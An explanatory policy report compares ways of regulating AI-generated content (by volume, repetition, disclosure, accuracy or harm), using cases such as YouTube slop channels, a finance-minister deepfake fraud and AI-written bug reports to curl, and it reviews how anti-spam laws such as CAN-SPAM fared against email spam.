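# Regulating AI-Generated Content by Volume, Disclosure, Accuracy or Harm

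## What a rule on AI-generated content can turn on

Rules on AI-generated content are the laws and platform policies that limit what people may publish, send or earn money from when an AI system has made some or all of it. Governments and platforms write them because there is too much of the material or it all looks the same, because viewers cannot tell where it came from, because it is false, or because it has hurt somebody. A rule that deals well with one of these problems may do nothing about another.

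Bandar Apna Dost is an Indian YouTube channel about a realistic AI-generated monkey who has funny and touching adventures in human settings. The *AI Slop Report*, a survey by the video-editing company Kapwing with data from October 2025, lists more than 500 videos on the channel, many of them variations on the same set-up, and 2.07 billion views. ("Slop" is the usual word for careless AI content made in bulk.) Kapwing estimates that the channel could earn about $4.25 million a year from advertising, but it extrapolated this from view counts, and the real figure may be quite different. It is hard to identify anyone the channel has harmed.

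The other case is a single video. In November 2026, police in Kozhikode, in southern India, opened a fraud investigation after a 63-year-old man lost 14.1 million rupees to a fake trading platform. According to Senjo M R's *Senior citizen loses Rs 1.41 cr in fake online trading scheme* (2026), the man found the platform through a Facebook video in which India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, appeared to promise attractive returns. The police called the video fake, and the article's summary called it a deepfake, meaning an AI-made likeness of a real person. Officials had already warned in August about a similar AI-generated video, which offered 550,000 rupees a week for an initial 22,000, according to News On AIR's *Government refutes fake video of FM Sitharaman promoting investment scheme* (2026).

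A weekly limit on how many videos an account may upload would restrict the monkey channel if the platform set it low enough. No workable limit would stop the minister video, because it is a single upload. A law that punishes anyone who takes money by impersonating someone else would apply to the fraudsters from their first victim, but it would not apply to the monkey channel even if the channel published another 5,000 episodes.

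### The triggers

Synthetic content means text, images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or substantially altered. Few people would call an essay synthetic just because software corrected the spelling. But if an actor is filmed reading a script that a language model wrote, only the words are synthetic, and a rule-maker has to decide whether to classify the video by its words or its footage.

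The trigger of a rule is the fact that someone must establish before the rule applies. For a volume rule, that fact is how much one person or account sends or publishes in a given time. The nearest precedent is the laws against spam email. For a repetition rule, it is how similar a producer's items are to one another or to existing material. High volume and repetition often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A news agency publishes hundreds of different stories a day, and a channel that posted the same plot once a month would be repetitive at low volume.

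A disclosure rule allows synthetic content but requires someone to reveal its origin, either with a mark (a machine-readable signal, such as a watermark or signed metadata) or with a label (a notice that people can see or hear). Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, is a disclosure rule. An accuracy rule applies to false or misleading content. A harm rule applies when there is a defined injury to a person or the public, or a serious risk of one.

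Some rules also need an origin test, which is a decision about whether a machine, a person or both made the work. Disclosure rules always need one, because proving that someone broke a duty to label synthetic content requires showing that the content is synthetic. Rules based on volume, accuracy or harm can usually be applied without one, since uploads can be counted without knowing who or what made them, and the man in Kozhikode would have lost just as much money to a skilled human impersonator.

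Platforms nonetheless add origin tests to rules that have other purposes. In *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, Hutchinson (2026) lists several recent measures, including Snapchat's decision to stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed. To apply that rule, Snapchat must find out whether AI was involved in making a video and whether anything else was. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, has argued against sorting videos this way. In a Wired interview quoted by Kapwing, he said that the AI content alone doesn't make a video with 75 percent of it better or worse than one with 5 percent.

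### The parts of a rule

A rule needs a trigger, evidence, a decision-maker, a sanction and some form of appeal. Debates about AI content tend to focus on the trigger, but two rules with the same trigger can work very differently if their other parts differ.

The criteria a rule can use differ greatly in how hard they are to establish. A platform can read the number of uploads from its logs. To measure repetition, it has to compare files or transcripts, which takes more work but can be automated. Origin is harder to establish, because the evidence is a detector's estimate, a mark that has survived editing, or the producer's own admission. Showing that content is false requires someone who knows the facts, and showing harm usually requires finding a victim or waiting for one to come forward. The burden of proof also matters. Doubtful videos stay up if the platform must prove they are synthetic,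 but come down if the producer must prove they are not, and a person who edits alone at home may have little proof to offer.

The decision-maker may be an automated classifier, a moderator, a regulator or a judge. Faster decisions tend to be less careful, and each decision-maker can reasonably impose different sanctions. A platform can remove content, show it to fewer people (as Snapchat does) or stop paying for it. Monetisation rules set a platform's conditions for paying a producer and are separate from its conditions for hosting the content. YouTube's rule against "generic or repetitive content" is a monetisation rule. Fines generally come from a regulator or a court, and only a court can impose a prison sentence.

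A sanction also has to hurt the producer it targets. Losing advertising revenue would probably put the monkey channel out of business, but it would hardly affect the people behind the minister video, because their victims pay them by bank transfer.

An appeal lets the producer show that the decision was wrong. Appeals matter most when the evidence is probabilistic, as it is with AI detectors, and their value depends heavily on whether the content stays up in the meantime. If an appeal takes six weeks and the channel is offline throughout, a producer who wins has still lost six weeks of viewers. Leaving the content up during the appeal exposes the audience to whatever risk it poses.

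### Why most triggers are proxies

A volume rule is meant to stop bulk material from crowding out other work, wasting people's time or driving advertisers away. These problems are hard to observe in a single video, so the rule-maker uses volume as a proxy, meaning something observable that tends to accompany them. Speed limits are a similar proxy for dangerous driving. They penalise a careful driver who speeds on an empty road and miss a drunk driver who keeps to the limit.

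The number of uploads leaves platforms little choice about what to base a rule on. People upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, according to Tubefilter's July article *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). Tubefilter (2025) took the same average from a company blog post in April 2025, and YouTube has kept it on its press page since, so the true figure may well be higher by now. Even at 20 million, reviewers who spent one minute on each video would need more than 40,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

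However, the number of uploads is a poor guide to what people watch. Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) reports research by the analysis firm Omdia, which found that the least-watched 99 percent of videos account for 9 percent of viewing time. A platform that checked only the other 1 percent would cover 91 percent of viewing time, but nobody knows on the day of upload which videos those will be. To see what reaches viewers, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and judged 104 of the first 500 Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos) in its feed to be AI-generated. That is one account at one moment, so the percentage is only a rough estimate, but AI video was clearly not confined to the least-watched 99 percent.

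Actual injury is what the rule exists to prevent, whereas the other triggers are proxies for it. But a rule triggered by injury can apply only after someone has been harmed. The man in Kozhikode made 30 transfers over 17 months, from June 2025 to November 2026, before the police registered his case. A rule triggered by a serious risk of injury can apply earlier, but then somebody has to predict which videos are dangerous, and has to use proxies to do so.

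### What producers do about a proxy

A proxy works only while it correlates with the problem, and enforcement gives producers a reason to break that correlation. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy, where central banks steered by measures of the money supply. Crooks, who applies it to energy-efficiency standards, states the general principle that a measure becomes unreliable once policy uses it as a target. When an online platform starts to penalise a feature that bad channels share, producers change the feature if that is easy and keep whatever makes money. After a while the penalty falls mostly on people who did not know about the rule or lacked the means to adapt.

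The clearest recent example is a network of YouTube channels that Tani (2026) investigated in *Paid actors, AI writing*. Its monologues against Democratic politicians in the United States had drawn more than 45 million views. Human actors read near-identical scripts that appeared to come wholly or partly from language models. Tani traced the network to a company called Virelox, whose casting notice advertised "consistent, high-volume work". A related listing offered $26 a video. Virelox's founder, Caleb Chan, replied that the company employs more than 50 writers, editors, researchers and hosts and uses no AI-generated presenters.

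That last claim may be true, which is why the channels are instructive. YouTube automatically labels AI-generated video, but a video detector has nothing to find in footage of a real man at his kitchen table. Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, believed the network used actors to avoid those labels. The network's motive is less certain than the effect, because The Next Web's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts* also reports Riddance's view that video models still struggle to produce convincing speech to camera. The network may simply have found that cheap actors gave better results.

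Repeated wording across channels would have worked as a proxy instead. Riddance compared the transcripts and found 304 script segments shared by two of the channels, and seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold". After Tani's article appeared, YouTube terminated 20 channels for breaking its spam policies, according to the company's statement in Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*. It did not rely on AI origin or falsehood.

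Producers can also get around volume rules by splitting their output over many accounts so that each stays under the limit. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (2026) describes at least 29 coordinated YouTube accounts that published over 7,300 videos between March and December 2025 using automated tools and templates. Each channel posted about two videos a day, fewer than many honest channels post. With all 29 active, the network would have posted nearly 60 a day. A limit of five a day per account would not have affected them, whether or not the producers had a limit in mind. New Geopolitics recommends that YouTube look for equivalent content and coordinated posting across accounts. That approach would replace the volume trigger with a repetition trigger and define the producer more broadly than a single account.

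### Two questions for every rule

Because producers adapt, it makes sense to compare the cost of the cheapest way around any rule with the producer's income. Adavia Davis, who runs a network of "faceless" YouTube channels, on which no presenter appears, told Fortune (2025) that he had revenue of roughly $40,000 to $60,000 a month and operating costs of about $6,500. At $26 a reading, his monthly profit would pay for roughly 1,300 to 2,000 actor-read scripts. A rule that producers can avoid at that price works more like a small tax than a ban. Producers can sometimes absorb the removal of their channels just as easily. Chan wrote that he had lost 95 percent of his channels in January, and in April he claimed to have more than 106 accounts running. He sells a service and may be exaggerating, but new accounts are cheap enough to make his claims plausible.

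The other question is which legitimate items or producers the rule wrongly hits. These are its false positives, and faceless channels are the obvious candidates. Plenty of people made them by hand long before video models existed, because they were shy, wanted privacy, or were explaining something that did not need a face. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that such creators now see YouTube's recommendation system favouring on-camera hosts over them, after a clean-up in January that removed 16 channels with 4.7 billion views. Their complaints are good evidence that false positives happen, but not of how often. Together with the case of the actors, they also show that a visible face can be a poor proxy for human work, since it let through scripts from a language model and counted against people who had written their own.

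Improving a rule on one of these two questions tends to make it worse on the other, because closing a loophole usually means widening the trigger. If YouTube had treated shared phrases as a sign of a coordinated network, it would have found these channels sooner. But one phrase that five of them shared was "Hey, everyone, today we need to talk about", and many legitimate creators open their videos in much the same way.

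## What volume and repetition do that a single item does not

A rule that counts uploads or compares scripts can catch producers who have never published anything unlawful or untrue. To justify such a rule, a lawmaker or platform has to show that a thousand acceptable items do damage that one does not. The items might use up the time of people who have to check them, make claims more believable by repeating them, or take money and search positions from everyone else.

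### Congestion

An editor or a software maintainer can handle only a limited number of submissions a day. Suppose a maintainer can handle ten reports a day on average. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where reports arrive at random and one person works through them, the average time to an answer in days is 1 ÷ (10 − daily arrivals). That is half a day with eight arrivals a day and two days with nine and a half. With twelve, the backlog grows by about two reports a day, even if every report is excellent.

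The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed submissions on 20 February 2023 because its editor, Neil Clarke, expected twice the usual number by the end of the month. It had already received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023). Somebody had to open the machine-written stories, even though Clarke called them very poor and was unlikely to publish one.

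The magazine reopened the following month. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counted 14,805 submissions for 2025, or about 1,233 a month, excluding the AI-generated ones whose senders he banned. The monthly average was about 130 higher than in 2024. Stories he only suspected of AI assistance rose by about the same number, which would account for all the growth.

Clarkesworld copes because software that Clarke wrote moves suspicious stories into a separate queue, which he reads himself. He said in 2025 that this system had got the magazine through surges much worse than the one that closed it. If the software wrongly flags an honest writer's story, the writer waits hours to a couple of weeks longer for a reply. Most of the burden falls on Clarke, who has also had to put off accepting stories in other languages.

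The curl project is a better test of whether quantity alone does harm than the flood at Clarkesworld, which does not want AI-written stories at all. curl is free software for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure* (2026). He spent much of 2025 complaining about AI-written security reports that described imaginary flaws. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he first asked reporters to declare any use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He then banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. At the start of February 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

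The imaginary flaws then largely disappeared, but the number of reports went up. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15 to 16 percent of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. It is hard to tell how much ending payments helped, because the AI tools were improving at the same time.

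The curl project received about ten reports a day for a week or so in October, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026. He wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. When people advised him to ignore the AI-written reports, he replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that most were accurate and that ignoring a real vulnerability leaves users exposed. He noted in his email of 16 October 2026 that the project had just published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release. A cap on reports low enough to keep the maintainers from being overloaded would probably have delayed fixes for some of those vulnerabilities.

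The maintainers chose to share the work instead. Since 26 October they have asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where volunteers can help check and fix them. However, this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit each flaw. The maintainers also limit contributors to two open code changes each at a time, whether or not they use AI.

The pressure has been uneven since then. In an email of 21 November 2026, Stenberg recorded a week with eight reports, none of them a real vulnerability. By 5 December 2026 the project had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication, and had put off 25 new findings from an Anthropic scanning programme until after its next release. It had also merged code from more people than in any previous year. Stenberg credits AI tools, which had overloaded the project's reviewers, with giving many of the newcomers the confidence to take part.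 Reviewers have to check the newcomers' code too.

### Repetition and belief

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before, even though repetition gives them no new evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) reported the effect in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*. On each of three occasions, two weeks apart, they gave college students 60 plausible statements and asked them to rate how sure they were that each was true, from one to seven. Twenty of the statements appeared every time. The average rating of these repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the statements that students saw only once stayed level.

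Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies in *The Truth About the Truth*. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.49 standard deviations, and truer than they had rated the same statements the first time by 0.39. Both are small to medium effects by the usual conventions.

*Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) tested repetition with claims that are harder to believe than trivia. Participants saw fabricated political headlines laid out as Facebook posts, then later rated the accuracy of those headlines and some new ones. Seeing a headline once before raised its accuracy rating, both in the same session and a week later. This happened even when the headline carried a fact-checkers' warning or went against the reader's politics. The increase was small, roughly 0.2 standard deviations, and people still found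 the headlines hard to believe overall. Repetition did not make absurd statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square, more believable.

The effect of a volume rule depends on how much each further repetition adds to belief. In *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Belief kept rising, but logarithmically, with the largest increase at the second encounter. On such a curve, a limit that cut a viewer's encounters with a claim from 27 to ten would leave about 70 percent of the increase in belief after the first encounter. Halving that increase would require cutting encounters to about five.

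A count of uploads doesn't measure the effect of repetition, which depends on one person meeting the same claim again. A repetition rule comes closer to capturing it. On the Virelox channels, different actors read near-identical scripts, so one viewer could have heard the same claim from several apparently independent people. It is unclear how often that happened, because Riddance compared the channels' transcripts but not their audiences.

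Repetition also makes true statements more believable, which is hardly harmful. If every item is true, the effect of repetition on belief supports a limit on volume only when the selection misleads, as when a channel reports every crime by immigrants and no other crimes. A rule against that would target a false impression, so it would be closer to an accuracy rule than a volume rule.

### Shared payments and search results

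Music streaming services often use some version of a formula that divides money among producers in proportion to plays. If a service divides $10,000 a month this way and a hundred musicians get 1,000 plays each, a play is worth ten cents and each musician receives $100. If someone then uploads 5,000 generated tracks that get five plays each, the service has to pay for 125,000 plays, at eight cents each. Each musician's income falls to $80 even though none of them has lost a listener, and the uploader collects $2,000 from tracks that earn 40 cents each.

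The musicians' loss comes from the plays, however, and they would still have $100 each if nobody had played the 5,000 tracks. If people enjoyed the tracks, the newcomer has competed successfully, as a popular band would have, and may even have attracted subscribers who enlarge the pool. The complaint is much stronger if bots played the tracks. A rule against fake plays would address that more directly than a limit on uploads, although high volume helps a cheat avoid detection, because five plays on each of 5,000 tracks look less suspicious than 25,000 on one.

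Space in search results is similarly limited, because the first page has only about ten places. Publishing more pages raises the chance of getting one. If one page in 10,000 reached the first page of results for some query, a site with 100 handwritten articles would probably get no places, while an owner with 290,000 pages could expect 29. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes an owner with 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to a single fictitious author.

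He and Govindan also sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries in 2025 and ran a detector over 15 pages from each site that they could check. They classified 13.6 percent of these sites as mostly AI-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8 percent of queries. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, at a median position of 12 rather than 11. Both percentages are probably underestimates, because the detector misses text from many newer models.

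This is good evidence that AI-written sites take up places in search results that other sites could have had. It is less clear whether searchers are worse off, because a generated page may explain well how to boil an egg.

### Supply and exposure

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) dispute that more content leads to more influence. Their article *Misinformation Reloaded?* is about false information, but much of the reasoning applies to other content. They argue that the internet already held far more misinformation than anyone could read, and that most people saw very little of it because demand and distribution limit exposure. A small, often strongly partisan minority consumes most of the misinformation, and extra supply gives these people more to choose from without making the group larger.

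Older data fit this account. *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) found that 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to fake-news sources.

The argument does not apply to congestion, because an editor's inbox has no audience whose tastes could filter it. Clarke had to deal with 500 stories that nobody wanted to read. The argument works better against the worry about repeated claims, since a video can't persuade people who don't watch it. Whether it answers the worry about dilution depends on the search engine or recommendation system, and Bing's rankings suggest that at least one of them was doing little to hold back AI-written sites.

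To test the argument, we need to know how much AI content people produce and how much of it others see. Production is easier to measure. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that in August 2026, about 24 percent of pages with enough text to test contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

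The Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, got a much lower figure from the same archive. It found strong signs of AI authorship on about 10 percent of pages in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Pew counted only the English-language pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for detectors' mistakes, including missed AI text. Pew's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports that the share exceeds one-third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that the dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

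Most of the growth in AI text has been on sites that other sites seldom link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by how many well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central tier, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, and on 27.5 percent in the least central, which includes sites for dog-walkers and hair salons. The two least central tiers accounted for nearly four-fifths of the overall increase since December 2021.

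Their link scores can also serve as a proxy for attention, because they approximate how much time someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. Weighting the tiers by their average scores for 2019 to 2026 lowers the share of AI pages from 24 percent to between 15 and 21 percent. This is only a rough guide, because people mostly reach sites through searches and feeds, but it suggests that AI pages make up a smaller share of what people see than of what is published, though not a negligible one.

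There are few direct measurements of what people see, and they are small. In one, Kapwing counted the AI-generated Shorts that YouTube's recommendation system put in the feed of a new account, which had no viewing history to suggest a demand for such videos.

Engagement is another indirect measure. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) compares kinds of misinformation on social media by how often they reach the top 1 percent of posts for reposts, likes and replies. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among those viral posts as among misinformation images in general, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times as common. Both ratios compare misinformation only with other misinformation, so the total that people see could still be small, as Simon, Altay and Mercier maintain. But the ratios make it hard to believe that most AI-generated items get little engagement.

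## What anti-spam laws regulated and what reduced spam

Email was the first medium in which almost anybody could write to a million strangers for next to nothing. Between 1997 and 2003, 36 American states passed laws against spam. *Spam Legislation in the United States* (Sorkin, 2003) found general agreement at the end of that period that legislation had failed. Spam later became much less of a nuisance to most people, though probably more because of mail filters than the law.

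### Bulk email or commercial email

Mail administrators and anti-spam groups generally define spam as unsolicited bulk email. Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists that mail providers use to reject spam, counts a message as spam if the recipient has not given permission and the sender is sending substantially the same message to many people, regardless of its content. Most American legislators instead defined spam as unsolicited commercial email, a definition that depends on the message's content but not on how many people get it.

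The bulk and commercial definitions both cover an advertisement sent to a million strangers, but each also covers email that the other leaves out. A candidate who emails every voter in a state is sending bulk email that isn't commercial. So is a fraudster whose messages imitate a bank's security warning, since they advertise nothing. A sales email to one purchasing manager is commercial but not bulk. Metchis and Singleton, in *Spam, That Ill O' The ISP*, point out that the commercial definition arguably covers even a CV sent to an employer.

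The bulk definition also needs a minimum number of messages. Metchis and Singleton found state laws that set it at more than two (Idaho), 500 (Kansas) and 1,000 (Louisiana), while most states didn't specify one. Some spammers added random characters to each message so that no two were identical. A law can count substantially similar messages as the same, but then someone has to judge whether messages are similar enough.

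Most American proposals covered commercial rather than bulk email because the First Amendment protects advertising less strongly than political speech, according to *Spam Law for the Internet* (Khong, 2001). A law on bulk email would also apply to campaigners and churches.

The Direct Marketing Association, which represented advertisers, wanted a third definition that covered only fraudulent email. Spamhaus' *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (2003) predicted that Congress would adopt something close to it and so legalise everything else. It forecast that 23 million small businesses in North America would then be free to send spam, and that the email system would melt down within 14 to 18 months.

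*False Claims in Spam* (2003), a study by the American consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives an idea of how much spam a law against fraud could have reached. FTC staff read about 1,000 messages: roughly 450 forwarded by members of the public, 450 sent to addresses that the agency had posted online as bait, and 100 from its employees' inboxes. They found signs of falsity in the sender line, subject line or text of 66 percent of the messages. The figure was 96 percent for investment and business offers but 42 percent for ordinary products and services.

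These signs of falsity did not prove that a message was false. Nearly half of the suspect sender lines implied a personal acquaintance, typically by giving only a first name. People who forward their spam to the government also may not receive typical spam. But even if every sign was a real falsehood, a third of the messages had none, so a perfectly enforced law against deception would not have applied to them.

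### What the CAN-SPAM Act requires

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, and it took effect on 1 January 2004. The Act covers email whose primary purpose is to advertise a product or service. Receipts, account statements and similar messages to existing customers are exempt from some of its requirements.

A sender does not need consent. A company may write to a stranger, or to ten million strangers, as long as each message meets the conditions that the Congressional Research Service's *Spam* sets out. The header, which records who sent the message and the route it took, must not be false or misleading, and the subject line must not be deceptive. The sender must identify the message as an advertisement, although the Act does not say how or where. It must also give a valid postal address, as EPIC's *SPAM* notes. (EPIC is an American privacy group.)

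Each message must also offer a working way to opt out, and the sender must stop within ten days after a recipient uses it. Under the FTC's rules, the sender may not charge for opting out or require more than an email or a visit to a web page. A company is also responsible for advertisements it pays someone else to send.

The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue, but ordinary recipients cannot. Damages can reach $250 per message, up to a total of $2 million, and a court may triple them for aggravated violations. The Act also overrode most state laws written specifically for email, except where they prohibited falsity or deception. California's near-total ban on unsolicited advertising never took effect. Delaware's similar ban dated from 1999, but Sorkin found that the state had never tried to enforce it.

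The Act uses volume only in its criminal part, which created five offences. Each requires "multiple" messages, which FindLaw's text of *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail* defines as more than 100 in 24 hours, more than 1,000 in 30 days or more than 10,000 in a year. Somebody who sent 100 a day would stay within the daily threshold but exceed the 30-day one on the eleventh day.

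Passing a threshold is not a crime by itself. The first offence in the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail* (2011) also requires using a computer without authorisation, the second an intent to deceive people about where the messages came from, and the third falsified headers. The other two apply to senders who register accounts or domain names under a false identity, or who falsely claim to own blocks of internet addresses. A shop that emails an honest newsletter to 50,000 people in one morning passes all three thresholds but commits no offence. The thresholds mainly spare people who forge the headers on only a few messages from prosecution.

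The offence about false registrations comes closest to a rule against account splitting. It applies to anyone who sends multiple messages from five or more accounts, or two or more domain names, after materially falsifying who registered them. It would not cover a sender who opened 200 accounts under his own name.

### Opting out and opting in

Consumer groups complained that an opt-out law puts the work on the recipient. If one in a thousand of the 23 million small businesses cited by Spamhaus wrote to the same address once a year, its owner would get 23,000 lawful messages, or 63 a day, and would have to refuse each sender separately. A national do-not-email list would have reduced the effort to one request. But the FTC advised against one in 2004, because spammers could use the list to identify real addresses and the agency would have had little means of identifying spammers who did so.

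Before the Act, opting out was also unreliable. In 2002, the FTC tested "remove me" offers in spam and found that 63 percent of requests either did nothing or brought more email. In 2005, its staff tested 100 leading online retailers. All of them offered a way to opt out, and 89 percent honoured requests. The 2005 result is encouraging about large retailers, but the two tests do not show how opting out changed after the Act, because the 2002 test used whatever spam had come in.

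The European Union eventually adopted the opposite rule. In 1999, the European Parliament rejected a ban on unsolicited commercial email by 266 votes to 137, as Khong records. A directive adopted in 2000 allowed such email if the recipient could clearly identify it as advertising. A later directive, which took effect in October 2003, requires the recipient's prior consent. The main exception is email to existing customers, but the sender must offer them a way to opt out.

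Under a consent rule, the sender must be able to show permission, so an enforcer does not have to prove that a message is false or that the sender ignored an opt-out request. But the enforcer still has to find the sender. Sorkin reported that European laws seemed to have had little effect, and cited an estimate that 90 percent of the email in question came from outside the EU. He was writing only months after the directive took effect, so his assessment applies more to earlier national laws.

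Canada's anti-spam law provides a later test. It took effect in July 2014 and requires express or implied consent for commercial electronic messages. Buying something implies consent for two years. The sender has to prove consent, and a company can face a penalty of up to C$10 million. The email-security company Cloudmark compared the months before and after the start date and found that spam from Canada fell by 37 percent and that Canadians received 29 percent less email of all kinds.

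Cloudmark's comparison had no control group, so other causes may explain part of the fall. The results are still plausible because Canadian companies had reason to fear the law, though spammers abroad had much less. Before the deadline, many Canadian businesses wrote to their customers to ask for consent and dropped those who did not reply, which would have reduced wanted newsletters as well as unwanted ones.

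### Labels in the subject line

Twenty states had required "ADV:" or a similar label in the subject line of unsolicited advertisements by the time CAN-SPAM overrode their laws, according to the FTC's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005). The labels were meant to let people delete all such messages or set their software to do so. Congress had asked the FTC either to plan a national label or to explain why there shouldn't be one.

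In the FTC's 2003 sample, 2 percent of messages carried the label. The rate may have been low partly because many senders had no duty to label their messages. Only five states had labelling laws in force when the study appeared, and the staff had drawn most of the sample from the second half of 2002. However, two industry groups told the FTC that few senders had complied, and the telecoms company MCI said that most of the emails it had examined after complaints carried no label.

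Enforcement was also rare. The FTC contacted the attorneys general of all 20 states and found one successful case, in California, which ended in a $2 million penalty for violating nearly every part of the state's spam law. Missouri brought two cases but could not serve papers on the defendants.

South Korea had more time to improve its rule. In 2001 it required a Korean equivalent of "ADV", and spammers began writing versions such as "A*D*V*", which people could read but a simple filter would miss. The legislature banned the altered spellings in 2002. Spam still did not decrease, so later that year the legislature also required an "@" sign and raised the fines. The FTC knew of no study of whether these changes worked. Japan introduced a label in 2002, and spam did not decrease there either.

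The FTC's main argument was that senders who ignored a labelling rule would gain an advantage over those who obeyed it. If a mail provider blocks everything marked "ADV", a law-abiding shop that adds the label loses its readers, while a fraudster who omits it gets through. The recipient then sees only unlabelled mail and may take the missing label as a sign that a message is not advertising. A spammer who is already breaking several laws has little reason to obey one more, and the label does not help investigators find him. Any duty to label AI-generated content gives producers a similar incentive to omit the label if it reduces their audience.

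Jon Leibowitz, one of the five commissioners, dissented. He agreed that labels would do little about fraud but thought his colleagues were wrong to judge them on that basis, because Congress had also wanted to help people avoid unwanted advertisements from honest companies. He cited a survey in which 82 percent of respondents counted unsolicited bulk email from legitimate businesses as spam. He also noted that legitimate marketers had lobbied against the label because they feared people would stop reading their messages.

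That last point is good evidence that a label would have worked on the companies that obeyed it. Leibowitz also answered the worry about blocking by noting that very few providers had used the state labels to filter mail. The disagreement is mainly about the label's purpose. It could have helped people sort lawful advertising, though the FTC's majority thought existing filters already did this. Neither side expected it to reduce fraud. The United States kept a compulsory label only for sexually explicit advertisements.

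### Jaynes and the anonymous pamphleteer

Virginia had one of the toughest laws and used the bulk definition. The law made it a crime to falsify routing information in connection with unsolicited bulk email, regardless of the email's content. The crime became a felony if the sender tried to reach more than 10,000 recipients in 24 hours, 100,000 in 30 days or a million in a year.

Jeremy Jaynes sent more than 10,000 emails on each of three days in July 2003 from his home in North Carolina to customers of AOL, an internet provider with servers in Virginia. The emails advertised products and contained false sender and routing information. A jury convicted him in 2004, and the court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

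In September 2008, the Supreme Court of Virginia overturned the convictions in *Jaynes v. Commonwealth* because Virginia's anti-spam statute restricted a substantial amount of protected speech. American law allows defendants to challenge a statute on that ground even if a narrower one could have punished them, so the court did not have to find that Jaynes had a right to send his emails, and it did not.

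Email requires every sender to provide an internet address and a domain name. Someone who wants to stay anonymous has to enter false ones, so in the court's view a ban on false routing information was also a ban on anonymous email. Because the statute restricted anonymous political and religious speech, which the First Amendment protects, the state had to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The court held that it was not, since Virginia could have limited the offence to commercial or fraudulent email. It observed that the Federalist Papers, which argued for the US Constitution under the pen name Publius, would have broken this law if they had been published by email. Virginia's legislature later confined the offence to commercial email.

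Virginia's law was struck down even though it required deception as well as volume, because the deception it punished, using false headers, was also the ordinary way to speak anonymously by email. The CAN-SPAM Act has a very similar offence, but it is limited to commercial messages.

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so AOL could refuse to deliver a million anonymous political emails even though Virginia could not imprison the sender. Spamhaus says that all internet providers ban unsolicited bulk email in their contracts, so the networks were already using the definition of spam that American legislators mostly avoided.

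### What kept spam out of inboxes

*Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), the FTC's report to Congress two years after the Act passed, assessed the law favourably. The FTC, other authorities and internet providers had brought more than 50 cases, and most legitimate marketers were following the rules. Spam made up 67 percent of the email passing through one filtering company's system in the first eight months of 2005, nine percent less than a year earlier. AOL reported that its members had received 75 percent less spam in 2004 than in 2003.

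The FTC was assessing a law that it enforced, although it hired two outside computer scientists to give their own opinions. Its evidence also suggests that filters did the most to reduce spam. Some providers told the agency that they rejected more than 80 percent of incoming email on connection because it came from known spam sources, and then filtered the rest. In the summer of 2005, FTC staff posted new addresses from two free email services online and tracked what reached them. One service blocked 86 percent of the spam and the other blocked 95 percent.

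Filtering explains why the amount of spam people saw could fall while the amount sent rose. If a filter lets through 5 percent of messages, a spammer has to send 20 times as many to reach the same number of inboxes, and he will do so if sending costs almost nothing. By 2008, the meltdown that Spamhaus predicted had not happened. The Congressional Research Service reported that year that the volume of spam was still growing, but that the share of users who called it a big problem had fallen from 25 percent in 2003 to 18 percent in 2007. In the 2007 survey, 71 percent of users had filters.

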